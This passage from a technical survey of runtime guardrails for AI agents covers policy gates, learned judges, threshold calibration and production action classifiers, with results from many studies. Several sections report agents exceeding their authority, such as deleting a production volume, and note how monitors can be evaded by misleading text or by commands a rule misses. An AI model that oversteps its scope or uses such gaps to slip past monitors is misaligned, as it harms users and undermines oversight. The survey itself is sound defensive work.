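In another test, DreamGuard monitored a working GPT-5.1 agent in 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The agent stayed safe in 35 of the unsafe cases, compared with 9 when it had no guardrail, and completed 47 of the harmless ones, compared with 49. With the best competing guardrail, it stayed safe in 32 unsafe cases, only three fewer than with DreamGuard, and also completed 47 harmless ones. DreamGuard had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 25 milliseconds per check, while the guardrails that asked a language model to reason took several seconds.

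DreamGuard can interrupt an agent, but it can't propose a safer action.

### Steering towards recovery

For some systems, stopping is no safer than continuing. Pandya and colleagues tested a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. If a guardrail blocks every command as the car approaches an obstacle, the car hits it. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore learns which actions lead away from failure as well as which lead towards it. It is meant to avoid failures before they happen, which is a different task from restoring an earlier state.

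The method extends the robustness margin to future actions. For each situation, z, it defines a safety value:

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

A policy here is a way of choosing actions. The minimum is the closest a run comes to failure, and the maximum is that distance under the policy that keeps the run furthest from failure. If V is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure. In the shopping run, the relevant margin is the budget minus the total at checkout, and V fell from $18.54 before the third removal to −$0.99 after it.

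ReGuard estimates the same kind of value for each action the agent proposes. If the value is positive, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value. Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a complicated task, so Pandya and colleagues used trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate them.

They tested it in three settings:

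- **Driving.** When ReGuard steered the car itself, using only a text description of the scene, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that knew the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and without special training, succeeded in 39.5%.
- **Shopping.** ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, while three smaller models managed four or five.
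- **Driver assistance.** ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

In the driver-assistance test, Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct turn direction, so the result measures ReGuard's ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to find a safe route.

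The driving test also shows why a guardrail has to learn detection and recovery together. Pandya and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and paired it with a skilled recovery policy. The combination barely improved on the unprotected agent, because the classifier usually detected the danger too late for any steering to avoid the obstacle. When the classifier halted the run instead, it had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

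ReGuard had the opposite problem and overestimated its ability to recover. It recognised only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail to save the car. It also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many software tasks lack, and it must be retrained if the definition of failure changes.

### When the model of the world is wrong

Each technique relies on assumptions about the world, and they fail in different ways when those assumptions are false:

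| Technique | What must be true | Guarantee if it is true | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness margin | The measurements and the rule are right | A correct measure of how close the run has come to a violation | Measurement errors carry over into the margin, and dangers outside the rule go unnoticed |
| Control barrier function | The equations of motion, measurements and braking limits are right | The machine stays in the safe set | If the errors are small and bounded, it stays in a somewhat larger set |
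| ProbGuard | The states capture everything relevant, and there are enough runs | The estimated risk is probably close to the true one | The estimate can be wrong by any amount |
| DreamGuard | New runs resemble those used to set its thresholds | About the chosen rate of false alarms, with no limit on misses | No limit on either error |
| ReGuard | The simulator resembles the world, and training succeeded | No formal guarantee | It may intervene too late or choose a bad recovery |

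The barrier function has the strongest guarantee because a designer can tell in advance how large an effect a given error will have. That makes it the best choice wherever someone can write down the equations. A designer can still use a learned predictor to warn of dangers that the equations leave out, but shouldn't let it loosen the barrier's limit.

### Robot dynamics and software dynamics

Some papers call the trajectory check a dynamics check. The term is exact for a robot because physical laws connect its motor commands to its motion. Engineers can measure its mass and braking rate, and a small measurement error usually causes a small error in the predicted position. People are less predictable, but their walking speed is limited.

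For a software agent, "trajectory" is mostly an analogy. A gate can calculate some effects exactly without a learned model. For example, removing a $34 item lowers the total by $34, and a transfer uses up a known part of a daily cap. But the gate has no comparable equation for predicting which tool the agent will call next or whether a summary will reveal something private.

Small differences can also have very large effects in software. Changing one character in a volume's identifier can make a deletion request erase a production database instead of a test copy. A guardrail can't slow the agent as it gets "closer" to the wrong identifier, because closeness has no useful meaning there. Bensalem and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as the contracts' assumptions fail. This requires measuring the distance between two behaviours,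 and they know of no measure that works for the meanings of an agent's plans.

The PocketOS deletion would have been hard to predict from past runs. If no earlier run had deleted a volume, a learned chain would have had no examples of what happens next, and its states might not have included the loss of backups. But Railway's documentation stated that deleting a volume deletes its backups. For a rare and irreversible command, a gate should look up the documented effects before relying on a statistical forecast.

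## Fixed rules: the case for deterministic policies and its limits

Once a gate has the facts about an action, it must turn them into a verdict. A deterministic policy does this with a rule in code that always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. The main alternative is a model judge, a learned model that scores whether an action breaks the policy.

### The case for fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules worry most about rare failures that do serious harm. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Hong and colleagues argue that this kind of improvement can't justify deployment where a single leaked patient database would cause severe damage. A learned guardrail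 isn't enough for such a company, because it can only make certain actions less likely and the company needs to rule them out.

An attacker can't use text to get an exception to a fixed rule, because the rule sits outside the model's context, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. In one τ²-bench task, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that agents without a gate handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts. With a gate that read the booking record, they succeeded in all 16. An attacker who could alter the record would still get the cancellation.

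Auditors can also rerun a fixed rule. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) replayed their gate's recorded runs and reproduced all 7,720 decisions.

Fixed rules run very quickly. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) took an average of 3 microseconds per decision. A language model that read the conversation before each change to the data made simulations 74% longer, with no significant difference in task success.

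The last argument for fixed rules is that they can fail closed, meaning that the gate blocks the action if something goes wrong with the check. LeanGuard does this when an order's status is missing or malformed. But failing closed is a design choice separate from determinism. Reddy and colleagues' gates are also deterministic, but they fail open, so the action goes ahead if a gate crashes. The wording of a rule also affects what happens when data is missing. In NOMOS, "block unless the user has confirmed" blocks the action when the confirmation is missing from the record, while "block if the recipient is unknown" lets the action through when the tool call has no recipient field.

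### Repeatable, correct and safe

Determinism makes a rule's verdict repeatable, but it doesn't establish that the rule is correct or that the system is safe. Arguments for determinism often conflate these three claims.

One of Reddy and colleagues' gates was meant to stop agents from breaking an airline's baggage policy. It blocked 42 changes, and 40 of those blocks were wrong. Because the gate applies fixed rules, it would make the same mistakes if it were run again on the same changes.

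Correct rules make a system safe only if they cover every serious harm, every action passes through the gate, and the facts the rules rely on are true. LeanGuard checks tool calls, so it can't stop an attack whose harm lies in the agent's reply. Such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

Fixed rules are not necessarily more accurate than a model. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compares three ways of judging the same structured facts: rules in a logic language called Answer Set Programming, a conventional program with hand-set thresholds, and a language model. All three gave the right verdict in all 20 test scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar cases. The advantage of the logic rules was that an auditor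 could trace each verdict to the conditions that produced it.

A deterministic gate still has a miss rate, because the actions it receives vary. Suppose a rule blocks every command that contains "rm", the usual Unix command for deleting files, and 970 of every 1,000 forbidden deletions contain it. The rule always treats the same command the same way, but its miss rate is 3%. If agents start deleting files with Python scripts instead, the miss rate rises even though the rule hasn't changed. Because the inputs to their environment check also vary, Bensalem and colleagues combine its yes-or-no verdicts with a probabilistic guarantee over a population of inputs.

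A fixed rule gives the same result each time it checks the same command, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting one that was blocked, whereas a judge whose scores vary might eventually allow it. But once an attacker finds a command that the rule misses, it will work every time.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray asks which policies a gate can enforce with no misses and no false blocks, assuming that it gets correct answers to any factual questions it needs to ask. The policy has to be a safety property, which means that every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing the agent does can make the run compliant again. The actions up to that point form a bad prefix. If P is the set of compliant sequences, then for every sequence x outside P there is some n such that

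x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y

A daily spending cap fits this definition. Suppose the cap is £100 per recipient, and the agent has already sent Alice £60 and £30. A further £20 would complete a bad prefix, because no later action can bring the day's total back down. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a new transfer of v only if

spent + v ≤ cap

It therefore blocks the £20 and would still allow £10.

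The policy "every payment is eventually confirmed" has no bad prefix, because a confirmation could still come however long a payment has gone unconfirmed. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the run violates the policy. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. Ray notes that an edit automaton could enforce the policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must allow or block each action before the next one is proposed can't.

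A designer can usually replace such a rule with a stricter, enforceable one. "No payment before its confirmation" and "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" are both safety properties, and the second allows at most one unconfirmed payment at a time.

Ray proves that being a safety property is also sufficient for a gate to enforce a policy, provided the gate's memory can distinguish good prefixes from bad ones. The gate refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix.

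### Which rules a program can analyse

Before switching on a set of rules, a designer may want to check that it can block something, since a set that never can is probably a mistake. Ray shows that whether a program can always check this depends on the rule language.

If the language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no program can always predict what the rules will do. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so predicting the rules would mean solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The gate can still check each action as it arrives.

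The question becomes answerable if counters can only go up, each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient uses only that recipient's record. Once a total has passed its cap, the exact amount no longer matters, so the analysis has finitely many cases to consider. It also needs to follow only one recipient, since one is enough to show that a rule can fire. The analysis may be slow, but its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the rules.

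This restricted language can express spending caps, quotas, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. It cannot express "total refunds may not exceed total purchases", because that rule compares two running totals.

### Writing the rules

Hong and colleagues examined the policies of three benchmarks and judged that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. For 95% of those, a simple check was enough, usually on the arguments of a tool call. These policies are unusually clear, since 85% of the 80 agent safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed stated no requirement precise enough to verify. Some gave only instructions such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

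AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
trigger  Transfer
check    !is_to_family_member
enforce  user_inspection
```

When an agent proposes a transfer, an AgentSpec rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or tell the language model to reconsider. If the model reconsiders, the final outcome is no longer deterministic.

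Most of the difficulty is in writing the condition. "is_to_family_member" is a Python function, and if it compares only first names, a transfer meant for the user's son Bob could go to a colleague called Bob without being questioned.

A simulated household robot carried out no hazardous instructions when it was constrained by handwritten rules. Without them, it carried out up to 79%, depending on the hazard. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test data, so the result shows that rules can stop dangers their writers know about.

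OpenAI's o1 then wrote the rules, which stopped 87% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

### Checking a translation

NOMOS compiles a whole policy document into rules. It splits the document into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to tools and to a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed". The same text can produce different rules on different runs, a problem that *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) also reports. NOMOS therefore repeats the matching five times and keeps the rules that appear in most runs. Ordinary code checks every candidate rule, and the gate then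 applies the resulting fixed set of rules.

The checks look for rules that can't work. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it. Other rules relied on information the tool never receives, or required the user's approval to look up a flight. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. When Yu and colleagues turned off the checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

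A rule can pass these checks and still be backwards. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

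Yu and colleagues used a separate set of handwritten rules to evaluate the finished gate. The share of the agent's data changes that violated a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. About half of the remaining retail violations were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

The handwritten rules also shared a mistake with the compiled ones. The airline doesn't let passengers change basic economy flights, but it does let them upgrade the cabin on those flights. Both sets of rules prohibited the upgrade, so comparing them could not reveal the error. A language model found it when reviewing the refusals against the full policy.

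Two other papers propose tests for a translation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks that every written requirement has at least one formal rule, because a gate can't enforce a condition that the translation left out. The backwards telecom rule would pass this test. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which requires the document and the rules to agree on what to allow in every state the system can reach. The telecom rule would fail this test, but to apply it, someone must again interpret the document to decide what it permits in each state.

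Mondl and colleagues use language models for this interpretation, translating policies into Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon Web Services. One model drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and another model compares the rules' meaning with the original policy. Cedar does not record earlier actions, so another component must supply the history for any rule about their order.

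Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy and coded guardrails for 23 of its rules. The test replayed 300 ordinary runs in which those guardrails had left no violations. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of them, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record.

Mondl and colleagues attribute the higher block rate to wider coverage of the policy. But they did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, and a gate that blocks nearly every write in ordinary work may be unusable. The rules that were triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have done this after a refusal, but the agent's actions were replayed, so it could not respond.

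### What a proof covers

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A permit authorises a kind of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement that applies holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no check has an error)

Suppose a retail agent tries to exchange an item and charge the difference to a gift card. The policy requires the card to be on the customer's account and the customer to have confirmed that exact exchange. LeanGuard uses up the confirmation when it allows the exchange, so the agent can't reuse it for another. Rules can also refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it.

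Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. This rules out a bug in the program that evaluates the rules. A language model helped translate the company's written policy into the formal one, and people corrected the translation, but the proof doesn't show that the two policies match. It also assumes that LeanGuard receives true facts and sees every important call.

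In the τ²-bench experiment, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and supplied one of those facts by deciding whether the customer had agreed. Its mistakes could give LeanGuard false evidence without invalidating the proof.

Across five models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the data, while agents with LeanGuard made none, as expected from the proof. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when its refusals included explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

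### When blocking raises task success

Reddy and colleagues found that gates can help an agent finish its work. They added four short checks to the τ²-bench airline tasks, where the booking tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

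Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong with no error message. A gate blocks the wrong change and returns a reason, so the agent can try something else. Of the 31 additional successes in the first experiment, 25 came on tasks where a gate had blocked an action. The reason given may account for part of the gain, but Reddy and colleagues did not test gates that refuse without giving one.

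The gates differed greatly in quality:

| What the gate checks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 100% |
| Whether the agent has read the record it is changing | 90 | 78% |
| Whether a baggage change follows the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Whether the agent is changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

Only the removal of the cancellation gate reduced task success.

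The gain depends on the tools and on how the benchmark defines success. τ²-bench counts a forbidden cancellation as a failed task, so a gate that prevents one removes a cause of failure. In the retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes, and adding gates produced no improvement. Likewise, Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS made agents more likely to complete an airline task several times in a row but had no significant effect on retail tasks.

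### Conditions that need judgement

Code cannot reliably decide some conditions, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray's theorem assumes the correct answers to such questions are already known, so it doesn't help find them.

A designer can sometimes replace the difficult question with one that code can answer. Yu and colleagues did this with a gate against the prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks. For payments, the gate's main rule checks whether the user named the recipient or has paid that recipient before. None of 288 attacks succeeded with the gate in place, compared with 46.5% without it.

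The substitute question only approximates the original. In 8 of the 288 runs, the gate let the agent make a payment the attacker had asked for, to someone the user had paid before. The gate also refused a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. Another rule, meant to block changes the user had not requested, allows most changes if the user's messages contain a word such as "update". A check this crude could have allowed the PocketOS deletion if the developer had asked the agent to update something in staging.

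Broadening a rule to stop attacks can also make an agent fail at more ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one NOMOS rule never blocked anything because it checked for a field that the tools didn't have, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs. After Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

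Better evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. When Ravindran and Deochake added an analysis of each tool's source code to ToolGuardian, its logic rules rejected two of eight harmless tools and restricted the other six, because legitimate administrative tools often have dangerous capabilities.

Mondl and colleagues warn, based on their field tests, that developers may turn the protections off entirely if policies are too narrow. A designer can reduce that risk by asking the user about doubtful cases, or by having a learned judge decide the one condition that needs interpretation and keeping the rest of the policy in code. With the second option, the gate will also make the judge's errors, both misses and false blocks.

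## Model judges: error rates and thresholds

A gate needs a model judge for conditions that code can't check, such as whether "clean up my branches" covers deleting a branch on a shared server. The judge reads a description of the proposed action and returns a score, s, usually between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the action if s is at or above a threshold, θ. The designer's choice of θ determines whether the gate more often blocks acceptable actions or lets unacceptable ones through.

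### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a judge scores ten emails for personal data. The five that contain it score 0.35, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The five harmless ones score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.65.

| θ | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.68 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The scores overlap, so no threshold avoids both errors. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives the judge's error curve. Researchers often summarise this curve with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant action. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the violation scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88.

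A designer needs to know the false-block rate at a tolerable miss rate and can't get it from the AUC. Ray found three judges with nearly equal AUCs whose curves had visibly different shapes at low false-block rates.

Ray also applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to a single decision by a gate. For any given information about an action, there is a best possible error curve that no combination of judges using the same information can beat. Once a judge is on that curve, only better information can reduce both errors at once.

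Even a low miss rate doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its work safely. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### How errors add up

If every one of H steps is an attempted violation, and the judge misses each with probability β independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss is

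1 − (1 − β)^H

With a miss rate of 1% and 50 steps, this is 39.5%. Most agents don't attempt a violation at every step. If each step is a violation with probability q, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

For the same judge over 50 steps:

| Share of steps that are violations | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The designer rarely knows q, and it can rise sharply if an agent keeps retrying a blocked action in different forms. The judge's errors also may not be independent, since a judge that misses one deletion may well miss a similar one. Even if they aren't independent, the chance of at least one miss is at most H × β, a cruder limit that comes to 50% in this example.

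False blocks add up across rules as well as steps. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models that score one tool call against 23 rules, after which code combines the scores. Jev 1.14, one of the strongest, raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the rule checks but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. If the false alarms had been independent, they would have interrupted about 44% of harmless actions, so they probably clustered on certain actions.

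### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target, whatever the distribution of the judge's scores. The designer collects n labelled violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × τ, rounded down

Suppose n = 99 and τ = 5%, so k = 5. If a new violation comes from the same source as the other 99 violations, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. The gate misses the violation only if its score falls in the lowest five positions, which happens at most 5% of the time.

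If k rounds down to zero, the only threshold that meets the target is one that blocks everything. With the five violating emails above, this happens for any target below 1/6, or about 17%.

Long episodes need far more labelled examples. To keep the share of unsafe episodes below δ, Ray's simple method divides δ equally among the H steps, so τ = δ/H. For a target of 5% over 50 steps, the miss rate per step must be at most 0.1%. Then k is zero until n reaches 999, so the designer needs at least 999 labelled violations to certify anything except blocking every action. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them. Because the calibration limits only misses, a single violation with a very low score could cause a great many false blocks.

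Ray's alternative is to calibrate on whole episodes. An episode counts as unsafe at a given threshold if any violation in it scores below that threshold. The designer picks the highest threshold at which

(number of unsafe episodes + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

where n is now the number of recorded episodes. The number of steps no longer appears. A 5% target needs at least 19 episodes, none of which may be unsafe at the chosen threshold. With 99 episodes, up to four may be.

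The drawback is that the recorded episodes must resemble future ones in full, including how often violations occur, and someone must label every step. Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next, so episodes recorded without the gate may not be representative.

Both guarantees are averages over the samples the designer might have drawn. If nineteen sampled episodes happened to contain no violations, the whole-episode method would allow everything, even if violations were fairly common. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter form of calibration, whose guarantee holds for all but a small, preset share of possible samples. It usually needs more data and gives a more cautious threshold, but is better suited to cases where one violation is very harmful.

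*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates thresholds for individual fields of a tool call, warns that fields from the same episode may be correlated. A thousand violations from 20 episodes can therefore contain much less evidence than a thousand from separate episodes. Some judges return only a verdict, with no score to calibrate. For these, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) adjusts the judge's prompt instead and certifies the result statistically.

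None of this protects against an attacker who changes what the judge reads. Misleading text, such as a false claim that an administrator approved an action, can raise the miss rate above the certified rate.

### Twenty-three judges and 132 instructions

Ray tested the calibration of 23 models, including general-purpose models and dedicated guardrails. Each model scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. The AUC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

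Ray repeatedly calibrated each judge on half the data and tested it on the other half. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because the calibration half contained only about half of the 35 violations, and the formula requires 19. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests.

The 5% result therefore reflects the shortage of examples and doesn't measure the judges' quality. The 78% result is more informative, but the judges saw only the instructions, without tool calls or history, and some of the attackers' goals would have been legitimate requests from a user. On a separate set of 60 labelled actions, which included tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to the same 10% target blocked only 3% of compliant actions.

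Ray then tested directly whether judges' risk ratings depend on where an instruction came from. The test used 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same text. The instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other, so only the first was authorised. A judge's score was the percentage of pairs in which it rated the unauthorised case as riskier, with ties counted as half. A judge that ignores the source scores 50%. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56% and rated both cases equally risky in 108 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored 97%, and one with half a billion parameters scored 50%.

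Recognising the source is only part of judging authority. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models, acting as agents rather than judges, on 135 pairs of scenarios. A model passed a pair only if it handled both scenarios correctly. The models passed 5.8% of pairs when nothing identified who had authority, and 49% when each tool result carried a source label and the models had a list of what the user was allowed to do. Even then, they failed 37% of the authorised requests. Siu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding software should check authority. In a gate, that would mean code that compares the source and the requester's role with a list of permissions.

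### Classifiers that approve actions in real products

Anthropic and OpenAI both use model judges to approve actions in their coding agents. Claude Code's auto mode lets some actions through by rule, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, and sends the rest to a classifier. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates with and without the second stage:

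| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but also misses more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for a drastic step like overwriting the shared history.

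OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review, which judges requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. It therefore wrongly blocked at most 0.9%, and perhaps fewer, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. It missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far, and 0.7% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The miss rate rose to 9.8% when the injection test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering, though many of the additional cases were minor. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

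People asked to approve every action may do worse than a model judge. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so the experiment probably understates how carefully people guard their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

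Miss rates were much higher in an outside test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old experiment files when the instructions didn't say whose. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones; Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%; and Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%.

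These rates are not comparable with the companies' own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a restriction that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so the judges had no way to know about it. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and component (or the protected branches), and resubmitted the same actions:

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
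|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" rates differ from the original ones because the checkers' decisions vary from run to run. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The added sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answers, but a real user's instructions may not be.

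### Giving the judge better information

A stronger model did not make up for the missing restrictions. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex's checker a more capable model, its misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused every second-stage request and the product treats a refusal as a block.

Facts about the target helped only when the judge was also given the restriction. Across ten model settings, the miss rate stayed at around 60% when Yang and colleagues added tool outputs and details such as the target's owner without stating the restriction. When they stated it, adding this information reduced the miss rate from 9% to 1%.

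This is a problem for Claude Code, whose classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile text, and removes the agent's explanations because they may be persuasive but wrong. But a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show who owns the job. A gate can reduce this problem by looking up the owner itself and passing only that fact to the judge.

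A judge may also need to know what a command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't named in the command. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with the network disabled, then gives a judge a short report of what changed. If the judge rejects the command, Caper restores the previous state.

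Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Judges that read only text tended to block both versions. Better information reduced both missed harm and unnecessary blocks, as Ray's result would suggest. Caper lacks that information when an action's effects occur elsewhere, such as a deletion on Railway's servers.

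Clearer policies can have a similar effect. Beno added examples and counterexamples to each rule's one-sentence definition. The share of violations that Jev 1.14 detected then rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells such a gate, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases. On a later set of new scenarios, these interruptions still fell from 25% to 6.7%.

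### Assigning each policy to a rule, a judge or a person

A designer can go through the policies one at a time:

1. **State the scope.** Write down which targets, owners and effects the policy covers, with examples on both sides of the line. Otherwise nobody can say what counts as a miss.
2. **Use a rule if trustworthy facts settle the question.** Amounts, recipients, credentials and the order of earlier actions usually belong in code.
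3. **Give a judge only the part that needs interpretation.** If a policy forbids sending personal data to unapproved recipients, code can check the recipient first, and the judge needs to read only emails to people who are not on the list.
4. **Measure both errors at the chosen threshold.** Multiply the miss rate by the number of violations expected in an episode, and the false-block rate by the number of compliant actions. If an agent proposes a harmful deletion once in 100 episodes and the judge misses 17% of them, one will get through about every 590 episodes. That may be tolerable for temporary files but not for a customer database.
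5. **Send the action to a person if the judge isn't accurate enough and such actions are rare.** People approve frequent prompts out of habit. If the actions are common, the designer should improve the judge's information, replace the policy with a stricter rule or reduce the agent's access.
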